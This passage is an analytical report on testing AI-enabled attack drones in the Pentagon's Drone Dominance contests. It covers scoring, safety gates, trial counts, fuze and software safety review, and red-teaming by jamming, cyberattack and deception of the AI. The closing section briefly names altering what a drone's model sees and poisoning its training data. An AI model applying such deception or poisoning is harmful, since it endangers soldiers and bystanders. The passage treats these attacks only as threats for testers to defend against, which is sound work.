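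The tracker listed the drones from Skycutter, ModalAI and Ukrainian Defense Drones as awaiting inspection. Roblin notes that the delay could be due to a problem with components or merely slow administration. An inspector can find a banned chip or a cracked frame, but is unlikely to discover that a drone sometimes locks on to the wrong vehicle.

The organisers could correct the imbalance by holding back part of the price until testers have flown a random sample from each batch. They could also make the firm repair or replace any drone with a safety defect at its own expense. A firm that stood to lose 20% for an unsafe batch would have as much reason to look for faults as it now has to meet the deadline.

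### The organisers' case

In the Gauntlets, troops who would carry the drones into combat decide how useful they are. The organisers' first argument for this is that officials writing requirements in an office may value features that a tired soldier cannot use. Metz said that soldiers' answers to one question, "Would you take this drone to battle?", correlated with every other measure in Gauntlet I. Some firms did poorly because of confusing controls or bad training materials, problems that a laboratory test might have missed.

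Frequent contests are another advantage. Lieutenant Colonel Leo Burkardt, who presented the Phase II tests to industry, contrasted the programme with the old practice of holding one competition and giving the winner a contract for a decade. "I'm doing a competition every six months," he said. He argued that battlefield requirements change about every 45 days, so the programme would accept a "60 percent solution" that arrived quickly. Senator Jeanne Shaheen thought even this was too slow, because Ukrainian manufacturers had told her they revised their drones every two weeks.

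The results support this argument. Swarm Defense Technologies, Vector and XTEND Reality won nothing in Gauntlet I but won places in Gauntlet II. Four of the original winners, Ascent, Auterion, Griffon and Ukrainian Defense Drones, competed again and won nothing. Past success did not protect these firms, which is rare in defence procurement. Prices also fell between the rounds.

The drones probably did improve, but the improvement in range does not show by how much, because the contest conditions also changed. Every long-range finalist in Gauntlet II had already passed a qualifier that required a 10-kilometre flight, whereas officials had chosen the first group on paper. The second group of operators was also due to have about three days of training instead of two hours, and firms could enter drones designed only for long range. Any of these changes would have raised the success rate even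 if nobody had built a better drone.

The soldiers' judgement also has limits. If their answers correlate with every other measure, they may summarise the flights well, but they add little information about faults that the flights did not reveal. A soldier who has just watched a drone hit its target will naturally want to take it into battle, but has no way of knowing how it would react to an ambulance.

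Repeated contests correct only the weaknesses that the organisers measure. Range improved because Gauntlet I exposed poor range and firms lost orders over it. If nobody counts attacks on the wrong object, firms could complete all four Gauntlets without getting better at avoiding such attacks. Troops also receive thousands of drones after each round, so drones already in service may have a fault that only a later contest exposes.

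### Designing to the score

Skycutter's victory in Gauntlet I is an example of fitting a product to a test. Its co-founder Vincent Gardner told Axios (*U.K.-Ukraine duo beats Americans at their own drone game*, 2026) that many rivals had brought "quite overengineered solutions". Skycutter's drone used a fibre-optic cable, so trees did not weaken its signal as they did its rivals' radio signals. Ukrainian troops like such drones for similar reasons. However, the cable adds weight, can snag and prevents the drone from circling back for a second attempt.

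For Phase II, the organisers required every drone, including fibre-optic ones, to have a wireless link, and had pilots fly the fibre-optic drones both with and without the cable. Skycutter came fourth at long range and won no place at close quarters, though so much else had changed that the new rule may not be the reason. Still, after a firm had optimised its drone for the first test, the organisers changed the rules to cover what that test had left out, which is how a series of contests ought to work.

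They could do so because a cable is easy to see, but designing to the score is much harder to notice in software. A firm might adjust its target recognition to lock on very quickly, accepting that it will sometimes lock on to the wrong thing. The adjustment looks like an improvement if the judges reward speed and accuracy against the targets on the range, and the range contains nothing that the drone must not hit.

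Under the Phase II rules, the organisers publish the leaderboard but not the scoring method or calculations. They had a reason to become more secretive after Gauntlet I, since firms cannot easily exploit a formula they do not know. But hidden scenarios already give much of that protection, and the organisers could publish how many points each part of the test carries without revealing the scenarios. Because the scoring is secret, outsiders cannot check whether a firm lost points for striking a friendly vehicle. The organisers also do not debrief unsuccessful firms, so a firm may never learn that its drone did something dangerous.

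The rules also let a firm that has passed the gates ask for its own "demo lane" to show abilities that the standard tests do not cover, and the organisers may count what they see there. This could reveal something useful, but the firm will naturally choose to show what works. Judges should give such a demonstration much less weight than a scenario that the soldiers designed.

### Choosing what to put at the gate

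Scoring works for qualities that a buyer would trade for one another. For example, a commander may reasonably accept a slightly heavier drone if it flies farther. If a failure would make a drone unacceptable regardless of its speed or range, a gate is more suitable.

Suppose a contest gives 50 of its 100 points for accuracy over 20 attacks, or 2.5 points per attack. Drone A makes one mistake, striking a decoy painted as a friendly vehicle, and drone B makes none. Drone A loses 2.5 points for the mistake but earns 4 more than drone B for faster setup. It finishes 1.5 points ahead, although it attacked its own side in one flight out of 20. In Gauntlet I, the gap between eighth and eleventh place was even smaller, at 0.3 points.

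The judges could deduct more points for the mistake, but a fast enough drone could still make up the lost points. With a gate, drone A would receive no order until its maker had corrected the fault and the testers had repeated the flights. At a minimum, the organisers should add gates for attacks on forbidden objects and for what the drone does when it loses its target or its link. They could still award points for target recognition and autonomy, but only to drones that had passed the gates.

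Firms would probably respond to a safety gate, because they have already responded to the gate on parts. Axios reported that Skycutter and SkyFall redesigned their drone to remove all its Chinese components, as the programme required. That requirement has also delayed thousands of drones because approved parts are scarce, and a safety gate would delay some too. A safety gate would be unfair if a single unlucky flight could eliminate a good product, and of little use if a drone could pass by flying past one decoy without attacking it, so the organisers would need to set a pass mark and a number of attempts.

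## Deciding how many trials are enough

An organiser who adds a safety gate to a contest must decide how many flights a drone has to complete and how many failures to allow. Both numbers depend on what the organiser wants to claim about the drone. Ten good flights are enough to show that a drone can hit a target, but far too few to show that it fails less than once in a hundred attacks.

### From a claim to a number of flights

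Suppose a drone has an unknown probability *p* of failing on any flight, and one flight's result does not affect another's. The chance that it completes *n* flights without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean record, testers set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Statisticians call the result the 95% upper bound. If the true failure rate were any higher, the drone would have had less than a 5% chance of completing every flight without a failure. Beyond about 30 flights, 3/*n* gives nearly the same answer.

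| Flights without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures at that rate in an order of 8,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 5,050 |
| 10 | 26% | 2,070 |
| 32 | 8.9% | 715 |
| 81 | 3.6% | 290 |
| 299 | 1.0% | 80 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 8 |

Firms in Project G.I. normally had to bring at least three prototypes. Companies in Gauntlet I averaged 32 flights each. In Gauntlet II, operators flew 1,858 sorties with 23 drone designs, an average of 81 per design. The prize for first place in Gauntlet II is an order for 8,000 drones.

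These figures are illustrations. The contest drones did not have clean records, and Harper reported that most of those in Gauntlet I failed to reach 10 kilometres. One failure in 81 flights raises the upper bound on the failure rate to 5.7%, and 20 failures raise it to about 34%. The bound is also a worst case, so a drone with 81 clean flights may be much more reliable than 96.4%, but 81 flights are too few to prove it.

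Showing 99% reliability takes 299 flights without a failure. Even a good product can fail this test, since a drone that fails only once in 1,000 flights has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299. An organiser can make the test fairer by allowing one failure in 473 flights, which supports the same 99% claim and cuts that drone's chance of rejection to about 8%.

Gauntlet II had 23 designs, and flying each one 299 times would have taken 6,877 sorties, nearly four times the actual total. It would be cheaper to choose the winners first and run the long reliability test only on them, before accepting the main delivery.

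### Ranking errors and lucky winners

A contest needs fewer flights to rank products than to prove them reliable, but the ranking can still be wrong. Suppose drone A succeeds in 80% of attacks and drone B in 70%. After 81 flights each, A will lead by 10 percentage points on average. The standard deviation of that lead, which measures how far chance typically moves it, is √(0.8 × 0.2/81 + 0.7 × 0.3/81), or about 6.8 points. B therefore wins about 7% of the time, if a coin toss settles ties. With 20 flights each, the standard deviation doubles to 13.6 points and B wins about 23% of the time. Reducing B's chance of winning to 1% would take about 200 flights each.

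Smaller differences are much harder to detect. If the true rates are 72% and 70%, the worse drone finishes ahead about 39% of the time even with 81 flights each. Yet a single place in Gauntlet II could be worth millions of dollars. Organisers could make the ranking fairer by saving some range time for extra flights by the products just above and just below the cut-off.

The top scorer is also likely to do worse later, because it probably owed some of its score to luck. If 11 drones are equally good and each succeeds 75% of the time, the top scorer will show a success rate of about 82% on average after 81 flights each, and about 89% after 20 flights each. A buyer who expects that rate in service will be disappointed, because the drone's underlying success rate is still 75%.

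New flights remove this bias. Firms that were lucky in Gauntlet II's qualifier had to fly again in the main contest, so their luck did not carry over into the final score. The repeat was useful because the qualifier, which Inside Unmanned Systems' *19 Companies Out of 49 Contenders Qualify For Drone Dominance Gauntlet 2* describes as "highly competitive", had cut 79 designs to 23. But the main contest also selects winners, so the Pentagon would need another set of flights to learn how good they really are. Officials rightly described the first leaderboard as "a snapshot" of how the invited firms had performed on the soldiers' missions, according to DefenseScoop (2026).

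### Why the real evidence is weaker

The calculations so far assume that flights are independent, but contest flights share weather, terrain and operators. If a drone flies nine times on a calm morning, the ninth flight adds little evidence to the first eight. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of flights by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of flights in each group and *r* is the correlation between results in the same group. With nine flights on each of nine days and a correlation of 0.2, the 81 flights provide only as much evidence as about 31 independent ones. If none of the flights fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3.6% to about 9%. The flights provide almost no direct evidence about conditions that never occurred, such as snow.

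Failures in service can be correlated too. All 8,000 drones in an order may run the same model, so if that model handles snow badly, one snowy day could disable most of the drones in use. Adding a second AI model as a backup may not help much, because the same unfamiliar image may fool both. Two neural networks that each fail once in 100 cases may therefore fail together more often than once in 10,000, as NVIDIA engineers explained to the National Academies committee for *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023).

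For rare dangerous errors, testers should count the opportunities for the error instead of the flights. If a friendly vehicle stood near the target in only five of 81 flights, a drone that never attacked it has passed five relevant trials. The upper bound on its rate of wrong attacks in that situation is 45%. More flights without a friendly vehicle near the target would not lower that bound, so the testers need flights that deliberately put one where the drone might attack it.

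Testers may also have to restart the trial count for everything a software change might affect. The Department of Defense's guidebook on AI-enabled systems gives frequent configuration changes and sensitivity to small changes in input as reasons why testers struggle to generalise from particular tests. It concludes that traditional comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible for many AI components".

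Official guidance does not offer a standard number of trials, so a contest organiser has to choose one and defend it. An official from DOT&E told the National Academies committee that the office's "tried-and-true" test designs were insufficient for AI and that it had no equivalent ones yet. In its later manual on AI, DOT&E tells testers to define their own criteria for adequacy. The Department of Defense suggests, for example, measuring how much the test data differ from the training data, and whether they contain the combinations of features that the system will meet in operations.

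### Spreading flights over conditions

Testers can learn more from the same number of flights by using a designed experiment, in which they vary several conditions at once according to a plan. The 36 combinations of weather, distance, light and jamming counted earlier would take 360 flights per drone at ten flights each. Two flights each would take only 72, and testers would still get 24 flights in each of the three kinds of weather and 36 under jamming, because every flight tests all four conditions. They can then use a statistical model to estimate how much each condition affects the drone.

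The order of the flights matters as well. If operators fly all the short missions first, they will have had more practice by the time they fly the long ones, and the drone may seem better at long range than it is. Randomising the order prevents this. In a contest, each competitor should also fly in every period of good and bad weather, so that nobody wins because they had better weather.

The drawback is that each combination of conditions gets few trials. If a drone fails half the time in fog at night under jamming, two flights in those conditions have a one in four chance of missing the problem. Planners can also leave out a condition that turns out to matter, which test statisticians call a Type III risk.

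Designed experiments are well established in defence testing. The National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998) proposed examining their use in operational tests. *How Much Testing is Enough?* (2019), by Wojton, Avery and Simpson of the non-profit Institute for Defense Analyses, found substantial progress in the Pentagon's use of statistics. It also noted that small programmes often cannot afford a specialist statistician but can consult the centre for test statistics that the Pentagon set up in 2012. A contest office should consult it before booking a test range.

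These methods assume that a system will behave similarly in similar conditions, which is a less reliable assumption for AI. Wojton and colleagues give the example of a program that learns to find the edge of a road by looking for a rise in the ground. It works on roads with a kerb or bank and fails on roads without one, even though a tester might consider the roads almost identical. They recommend that testers run exploratory experiments to learn how the system makes decisions before they design the main test. However, there is no established method for deciding how much exploration is enough.

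### Simulation checked against flights

A simulator can run far more trials than a test range can. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems recommends alternating between large batches of simulated trials and small numbers of realistic ones. The simulator shows where the system easily succeeds or certainly fails, so testers can use the realistic trials for the uncertain cases in between. If the realistic results differ from the simulated ones, the testers correct the simulator and run the batch again. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis et al., 2024) proposes a similar approach for AI.

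Suppose a simulator predicts that a drone will hit its target in 90% of attacks in fog. Testers fly 20 such attacks and the drone hits 12 times. If the prediction were right, a result this poor would occur in fewer than one in 1,000 sets of 20 flights, so the simulator's prediction for fog is probably wrong. Eighteen hits would support the predicted hit rate, but 20 flights would be too few to confirm a simulated estimate that the drone attacks the wrong vehicle once in 1,000 times. That estimate would still depend on how well the simulator models fog, cameras and vehicles.

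DOT&E's manual requires test strategies for AI to include simulation of "infrequent and dangerous conditions", which seems right because those conditions would often go untested otherwise. The expense comes early, since somebody has to build the models and collect flight data to check them. Testers also need the firm's actual software, which they may not get unless the contract provides for it. Some of that software runs only at normal speed, so testers cannot simulate thousands of missions overnight. For a drone that the Pentagon will replace in six months, a detailed simulator may be worthwhile only if it works with several firms' products.

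### Pooling results and stopping early

Testers can combine data from successive contests. Wojton and colleagues describe how analysts pooled results across the ten versions of the Stryker armoured vehicle and estimated reliability more precisely, even for versions that had not failed in testing. But pooling makes sense only if the analysts account for differences in the product, the operators and the conditions.

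The Gauntlets differed in all of these, so an analyst might count each flight from the first round as half a flight. A drone with 32 clean flights in Gauntlet I and 81 in Gauntlet II would then have the equivalent of 97, which lowers the bound only from 3.6% to about 3.0%. The weight of one half is a judgement, and the analyst should choose it before seeing whether it helps the product.

Pooling also requires everyone to define a failure the same way. In the competition to build the Joint Light Tactical Vehicle, a replacement for many of the US military's Humvees, only one of three firms met its target for improving reliability by the time of the operational test. That firm had scored its own earlier tests using the official definition of a failure, so it knew which faults to correct first. A drone contest could publish its definition with the call for entries at almost no cost.

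Sequential testing saves flights by letting testers decide as results arrive whether to continue. In a test that requires 299 clean flights, a drone that fails 10% of the time will be eliminated after about ten flights on average. Testers can then use the range for better products. But the schedule is unpredictable, which is awkward when soldiers and 19 companies have travelled to the same base for a few weeks.

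The organisers must set the stopping rule in advance, including any right to repeat the test. A drone that fails 5% of the time has a 36% chance of completing 20 flights without a failure. If its maker can repeat the test twice, the chance of passing at least once rises to 74%, even if the engineers change nothing.

### What cheap drones can get away with

Supporters of fast contests can reply that expendable drones need far less reliability than crewed aircraft. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that the Pentagon should adapt its test safety policies because failures of uncrewed systems pose a different risk to human lives (CNAS, 2025). For some failures, sending more drones can make up for lower reliability. If a $4,500 drone misses 20% of the time, a commander can send two for $9,000, and both will miss only 4% of the time. Taking months to raise the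 success rate from 80% to 95% could easily be a mistake when troops need drones now.

This holds when the failure does no harm beyond the lost drone and missed target, and the second drone is likely to work even if the first did not. A loose connector or a weak battery often meets both conditions. It does not hold if both drones fail for the same reason, such as a jammed frequency or snow that causes errors in their shared software.

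It is also wrong for failures that injure people. Sending a second drone makes a miss less likely, but it makes it more likely that a drone will arm too early or attack a friendly vehicle. At one such error per 1,000 flights, an order of 8,000 drones would produce about eight. Ruling out a higher rate takes roughly 3,000 trials that test for that danger without a failure, and nobody is likely to fly that many for each software version. Organisers should instead combine fewer, targeted trials with simulation and with safeguards that engineers can check directly, such as a fuze that cannot arm near the operator.

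## Clearing munitions and control software as safe to handle and use

Engineers can check on a workbench that a fuze will not arm near the operator, and much of the work of clearing a weapon as safe is of this kind. A small attack drone presents four main dangers to its own side:

- *Early arming.* The fuze becomes ready to fire while a soldier is holding the drone or standing near it.
- *Armed return.* The drone misses its target and comes back, or lands near troops, with its fuze still live.
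- *Battery fire.* A damaged lithium battery burns next to the warhead in a rucksack or storage crate.
- *Software fault.* A program sends the command to arm or fire at the wrong moment.

In July 1967, a power surge launched a rocket from an aircraft parked on the carrier USS Forrestal. The rocket hit another aircraft, and the resulting fire and bomb explosions killed 134 sailors. The Navy's investigators found that crews had been connecting the rockets' firing circuits earlier than the rules allowed, to speed up launches. The ship was at war, but crews in a contest with a fixed date may feel similar pressure to hurry.

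### Safe-and-arm devices

A safe-and-arm device sits between the firing signal and the explosive to keep a warhead from going off too early. A mechanical device might hold a metal barrier in front of the main charge, while an electronic one can keep the firing circuit unpowered.

The fuze standard MIL-STD-1316 requires at least two independent safety features. In an artillery shell, the strong acceleration of launch can release one feature, and the shell's spin can release the other. A small drone takes off gently, so a motion sensor may not distinguish a launch from a soldier running with the drone on his back. Designers therefore rely more on timers and radio commands. The Defense Standardization Program lists new safety criteria for remotely controlled fuzes among the standards that the review boards use.

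The Drone Dominance Program sets its minimum safety requirements in the rules of the Lethality Prize Challenge, a contest for drone warheads. The device must visibly show whether it is safe or armed, have a timer that prevents arming until the drone is a safe distance away, and arm on command. It must also be able to end the mission or make the fuze permanently harmless. These functions address early arming and, in part, the risk of drones returning while armed. They do not cover battery fires, which reviewers have to consider separately.

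### Rating a hazard under MIL-STD-882E

MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's system safety standard, gives engineers a common way to rate hazards. They first judge how severe an accident could be. "Catastrophic" includes death and permanent total disability. "Critical" includes permanent partial disability, or injuries that hospitalize at least three people. An injury is "marginal" if it makes someone miss at least one day of work, and "negligible" if it is less serious than that. Engineers then estimate how likely the accident is over the life of one item. The table uses the example probabilities in the standard's appendix.

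| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (under 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

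Suppose a drone falls just after take-off and explodes beside its crew. The explosion could kill them, so the hazard is catastrophic. If one drone in 50 falls this close, and the fuze has already armed in one in ten of these falls, the accident will happen in one launch in 500. Each drone flies only once, so this is also the probability over its life, and the risk is high.

The Phase II rules require at least 45% of the drones to come with live warheads, which is at least 27,000 drones if the Pentagon buys the planned 60,000. If one launch in 500 ended in an accident, launching those 27,000 would cause about 54 explosions beside their own crews.

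Under the standard, engineers should remove a hazard through design if they can. Otherwise they should add safety devices, then warnings, and rely on training and procedures last. A timer that prevents early arming is therefore a stronger remedy than telling soldiers to wait. If the timer fails once in 1,000 uses, the accident rate falls to one in 500,000, and the chance of at least one such accident among 27,000 drones is about 5%.

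The table still rates that risk as serious. A second timer would reduce it to medium, but only if no single fault, such as one in a shared processor, could defeat both. The prize rules require only one timer and list a redundant one as desirable.

The rating also determines who may accept the remaining risk. A programme manager can accept a medium risk, but only a more senior official can accept a serious or high one. User representatives must formally agree first, according to the Department of Defense's *Preparation Guide for the Joint Services Weapon Safety Review Safety Data Package* (2014).

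Test flights alone could not demonstrate such small probabilities of failure. A claim of one failure in 1,000 requires about 3,000 runs, but a machine can easily run a timer that many times on a bench.

### Software in the firing chain

Engineers can rarely estimate how often a program will fail, so MIL-STD-882E rates software by combining the severity of the possible accident with the amount of control the program has. At the highest level of control, the program operates dangerous hardware and nothing else can detect a mistake and intervene in time. If such a program could arm a warhead beside the crew, engineers must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and then run in-depth safety tests.

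A firm can reduce this work by giving the program less control. The standard no longer calls for analysis of the code if the program can only request arming, and independent circuits must complete the command and guard against each dangerous fault. JS-SSA (2018), a guide from the services' joint software safety authorities, has engineers assign a criticality level to each software function. They can then concentrate on the few functions that arm and fire the weapon.

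There is good reason to keep learned models out of the firing chain, because reading a neural network's code does not reveal which images will confuse it. An engineer can verify a timer check by reading its code, so a small conventional program and separate hardware could control the arming while the network steers the drone. That would protect the crew at launch, though an armed drone could still choose the wrong target.

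### The joint weapon safety review

The Department of Defense's *Joint Services Weapon Safety Review (JSWSR) Process* (2014) sets out a joint safety review for weapons, ammunition and other explosive items that two or more parts of the Pentagon intend to use. The weapon safety boards of the Army, Navy and Air Force work together on the review and issue one set of findings, so a firm should not have to satisfy each board in turn.

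The boards judge a weapon mainly from its safety data package, a detailed study that the programme manager should approve before submission. A coordinator from the lead service helps decide which parts of the standard outline apply. The package has to:

- describe hardware that represents the production version, including its explosives, batteries and safety features, and identify the software version;
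- follow the weapon step by step from storage to target;
- list the hazards, their ratings and the measures that reduce them;
- report any failure to meet the fuze standards;
- include signed acceptance of the remaining risks.

Specialist panels on fuzes and software also examine the design, and the package must include a plan for resolving any problems they have found.

The boards' findings then support a safety release. A limited release might let one trained unit fire the drone on one range in a particular month, while a full release would let troops use it generally under its manual's instructions. XTEND, a Gauntlet II winner, has reported that the Army's fuze safety board gave its arming system a limited approval covering an operational assessment, according to BriefGlance's *XTEND Secures U.S. Army Safety Board Approval for FPV Drone Systems*.

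The difference matters because a test range provides much of the protection. *Small drone live-fire sorties accelerate Army drone dominance* (Rider, 2025) describes the precautions at a live-fire drone event the Army held at Fort Rucker, Alabama, in August 2025. Soldiers began with inert munitions nine days before the main demonstration. Safety staff assessed the risk of every munition and considered shelter and the number of people nearby. Of the 180 sorties, 17 carried lethal payloads. A soldier launching the same drone from a crowded trench would have few of these protections, so a successful range event is weak evidence for a full release.

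Army evaluators have made safety releases faster and more flexible. They traditionally limited each release to a particular unit, place and period. They now waive some releases and issue others without an expiry date, provided that the hardware and software do not change, as Sumpter (2025) explains in *ATEC streamlining Safety Release process to accelerate evaluation*. One release can also cover a group of commercial drones on the Blue UAS list, but only if they are unarmed. This limit seems sensible because unarmed drones share many hazards, while each warhead and fuze adds its own.

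### Fitting the review into a contest

S2MARTS's Phase II request did not require firms to have joint approval to apply or to fly in the qualifier, where they used training payloads without explosives. Each live payload needed approval or an approved waiver before Gauntlet II. The boards therefore did not have to review dozens of designs that the qualifier would eliminate.

The training payloads had to contain the same safe-and-arm device as the live ones. Testers could therefore have collected safety evidence during the qualifier at little extra cost by recording when each device armed and whether it returned to safe. A payload that flew 20 times on each of ten drone designs would have provided 200 records.

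The schedule left little time to correct a fault. Prize winners had to deliver their payloads for review by 22 June 2026, and the organisers expected the review to take about 45 days, until early August. That was about three weeks before the Gauntlet and a week or so before firms had to deliver their drones and munitions. A firm that learned in the last days of the review that its timer was unsafe could hardly have redesigned and retested it in time.

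The Secretary of Defense's memorandum *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025) also pushes for speed. It requires weapons boards to respond within 30 days to requests to arm small drones and calls for battery certification within a week. It also directs the services to exempt small drones from airworthiness and material release requirements, with few exceptions. The memorandum does not abolish the weapons boards, and a board could meet the 30-day deadline by asking for more evidence. A week may be enough to check existing battery test reports but leaves little time for new tests.

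The waiver could have been a reasonable exception or a large loophole, depending on how officials used it. It is unclear how many waivers they granted. The request does not specify who could approve one or on what grounds, and Harper's report on the results does not mention waivers.

A waiver is much easier to defend for a few live shots by trained staff, with everyone else far away, than for an order of 8,000 drones. The request's section on the main deliveries sets rules for storing and shipping munitions but does not state that a waiver expires after the Gauntlet. The individual agreements or the Pentagon's general rules may require full approval at that point, but a reviewer should check whether they do.

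The U.S. Air Force has a more explicit procedure for urgently needed items that cannot complete its normal munitions certification in time. For items under its munitions board, the board's chair must sign a memorandum documenting the hazards. A contest could do the same and also give every waiver an expiry date, a limit on who may use the weapon and a list of the missing evidence.

### The Lethality Prize Challenge

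The cash prize in the Lethality Prize Challenge was $10,000. The larger reward was the government's offer to complete the joint review and limited safety releases for the winners at no cost, which the organisers valued at about $500,000 per firm. The winners' products also went on a list of "preferred munitions" for the drone makers in Phase II. Officials promised design feedback and help with documents but did not guarantee approval.

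The free review could help a small company a lot. Bravo Ordnance, one of the five winners, started in 2025 with $3.5 million in venture capital, according to C4ISRNET's *Pentagon reveals preferred munitions for one way attack drones* (2026). Paying for the review would have taken about a seventh of that money. In Breaking Defense's *Five companies win DoD’s Drone Dominance small drone ‘Lethality Prize Challenge’*, Bravo's chief strategy officer said its munition could now clear the safety review in eight weeks instead of months or years.

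The subsidy lets the Pentagon keep the safety requirement without limiting the market to firms that already have specialists and money. Subsidizing five reviews at $500,000 each costs $2.5 million, under 1% of Phase II's minimum budget of $300 million.

The offer does not remove every barrier. Each winner had to supply ten live and ten training payloads of every type for evaluation. At the Phase II price of $3,250 each, one set of 20 would cost $65,000, and early prototypes may well cost more. The organisers also made the offer to Northrop Grumman, an established weapons maker that could surely have paid for its own review. Twelve of the 17 firms that entered did not receive the offer and could supply drone makers only with a munition that had qualified independently.

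Officials also had only five working days to make their selection from written submissions of up to 12 slides and 25 pages of supporting documents. They would have done better to offer every credible entrant an early design check and reserve the full review for firms that passed. Even full reviews for all 17 would have cost about $8.5 million, under 3% of the Phase II minimum, although the boards might not have had enough staff.

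Another difficulty is that the boards review each payload together with its drone, and five payloads and 23 drone designs could form 115 combinations. The organisers encouraged firms to use a common connection for power and data because it makes each combination easier to check. But it does not guarantee that a drone's radio will not interfere with the fuze, or that its battery is safe beside the warhead.

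If a firm's improvements between the qualifier and the Gauntlet could affect safety, the weapon may also need another joint review, according to AcqNotes' *Joint Services Weapon Safety Review Process*. A practical compromise would be to freeze the battery, the arming device and all software that can communicate with the arming device once the review begins, while letting firms keep improving the camera or navigation.

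### Safety documents for Phase III

The Phase III request comes with two safety documents, "Weaponized UAS Software Safety Program" and "Vendor's Guide to Data Requirements for Weaponized UAS Safety Concurrence". NSTXL's summary does not explain what they require or at which stage firms must comply. "Concurrence" suggests that safety officials have to agree to something, but it is unclear from the title whether a firm needs their agreement to fly, to enter Gauntlet III or only to deliver its order.

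Existing guides suggest that a useful software package would name the exact version, list every function that could contribute to an accident, rate each one, and link it to a safeguard and a test result. The best time to ask for the list of functions is before the first flight evaluation, when a firm can still move arming out of its main flight software. The full test results could wait until the production stage but should arrive before soldiers handle live warheads.

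Phase III also has a separate entry path for eligible Gauntlet II winners. Officials should require any winner that competed under a waiver to complete the missing safety work before using that path.

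## Red-teaming: jamming, cyberattack and attacks on the AI

A weapon safety review deals mostly with accidents, but an enemy will try to make a drone fail on purpose. Reports on defence technology often use "red-teaming" for any test of this threat, although a drone that flies well under jamming may still accept a false software update. Three kinds of attack need separate tests:

- *Electronic attack.* The red team jams the radio link between drone and operator, or blocks or fakes the satellite signals that the drone uses to navigate.
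- *Cyberattack.* The red team breaks into the drone, its control station or its supplier's computers, for example to steal data or tamper with an update.
- *Deception of the AI.* The red team alters what the model sees, such as a vehicle's markings, or "poisons" the data that developers use to train it.

| | Electronic attack | Cyberattack | Deception of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can run it | Military jamming units at an approved range | Government or hired security specialists | Machine-learning specialists working with field testers |
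| Main cost | Range time, modern jammers and months of seeking permission | Skilled staff, software access and spare drones | Access to the model and its data, then field trials |
| Typical result | Hit rates with and without jamming | A list of weaknesses, with proof of what an intruder could do | The fall in recognition or mission success under attack |
| Best stage | Qualifier and main contest | After the field has narrowed, before delivery | Computer tests on finalists, field tests on winners |

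Jamming is the easiest attack to include in a contest because one set of jammers can test every entry and the soldiers see the result immediately. A cyber team has to study each product separately, which would have been impractical for the dozens of designs at the Gauntlet II qualifier.

### Jamming tests so far

In June 2025, DIU tested long-range attack drones in Alaska for a project called Artemis. The drones had to find and hit targets while soldiers jammed their navigation and communications. Defense News' *Jammed and confused* (2025) describes how one company's drone repeatedly failed to find its target and crashed into a hill. A drone from the other company at the test flew past its target, hit the ground and caught fire. By the end of the four-day test, both companies' drones were getting closer to their targets.

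Trent Emeneker, who helped run the tests for DIU, would not blame the jamming before his staff had analysed the data, because software bugs could also have contributed. Testers can separate the two causes by flying the same mission with the jammers off. If a drone hits 16 of 20 targets without jamming and 8 of 20 with it, the jamming has probably halved its hit rate. If it hits 8 both times, it has a fault that doesn't depend on jamming.

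The jammers also need checking. Much of the Army unit's equipment in Alaska was over 20 years old and designed for Iraq and Afghanistan, according to Defense News' *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing* (2025). It was poorly suited to disrupting the drones' command links, so the testers jammed satellite navigation instead. A drone that kept its link in such a test might still lose it to a modern jammer. A useful test report therefore has to describe the jamming as well as the drone's performance.

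Jamming has since become a routine part of the Drone Dominance contests. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Program Qualifies 48 Companies For Gauntlet 2 Trials* reported before the event that the organisers planned to run Gauntlet II under continuous jamming, unlike Gauntlet I. Their rules described performance with degraded radio or satellite signals as "paramount". Close-quarters drones also had to pass an entry test at the qualifier by flying into a building amid radio interference like that of a city, while long-range drones had no equivalent test. The test is a sensible minimum, but a city's background noise is much easier to overcome than an enemy who is trying to break the link.

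The published results show little about how well the winners resisted jamming. All the long-range finalists reached 15 kilometres, but Harper does not report whether the jammers were on during those flights or how many attacks succeeded under jamming.

For Phase III, the Pentagon plans a "semi-persistent" test environment that may include GPS jamming and other defences against drones. According to S2MARTS, the environment will concentrate on conditions that firms cannot recreate on their own, so that they can improve their drones in weeks instead of months. This is better than jamming drones only at the final contest, when it is too late to fix them. But firms may tune their drones to the jammers they practise against, so the organisers should keep some kinds of jamming for the contest.

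### Spectrum limits at US ranges

A jammer can affect aircraft, phones and emergency services outside the test range. Testers therefore need approval from the Pentagon's spectrum managers and often from two civilian agencies, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC).

Only two US sites regularly host GPS and cellular jamming, White Sands in New Mexico and the Nevada Test and Training Range, according to a military manual cited in Defense One's *Special operators seek expanded electronic, drone warfare test sites in the US* (2025). Other bases do so occasionally. The FAA must grant permission and warn pilots how long the disruption will last. By December 2025, it had issued only ten such warnings that year. Special forces instructors travelled as far as Alabama to practise with other kinds of jamming, but they could not switch on GPS jammers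 there.

These limits are hardest on small firms. White Sands is in heavy demand from the military's most complex programmes. Emeneker began looking for a site the summer before the Alaska trial and would have preferred Ukraine, but could not get approval. Well-funded start-ups can arrange their own tests in Ukraine, but smaller ones usually cannot. Most of the firms in Alaska were flying their systems outside a laboratory for the first time. A contest score under jamming may therefore partly reflect which firms could afford to practise.

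Lieutenant Colonel Burkardt, who briefed industry on Phase II, acknowledged that both government and commercial ranges have this problem. Inside Unmanned Systems reported that officials were working on faster permissions but had no near-term solution. In April 2026, the FCC (2026) said its experimental licensing can be slow, burdensome and limited to particular places. It asked for comments on ranges with advance clearance and on blanket permission for qualified drone developers.

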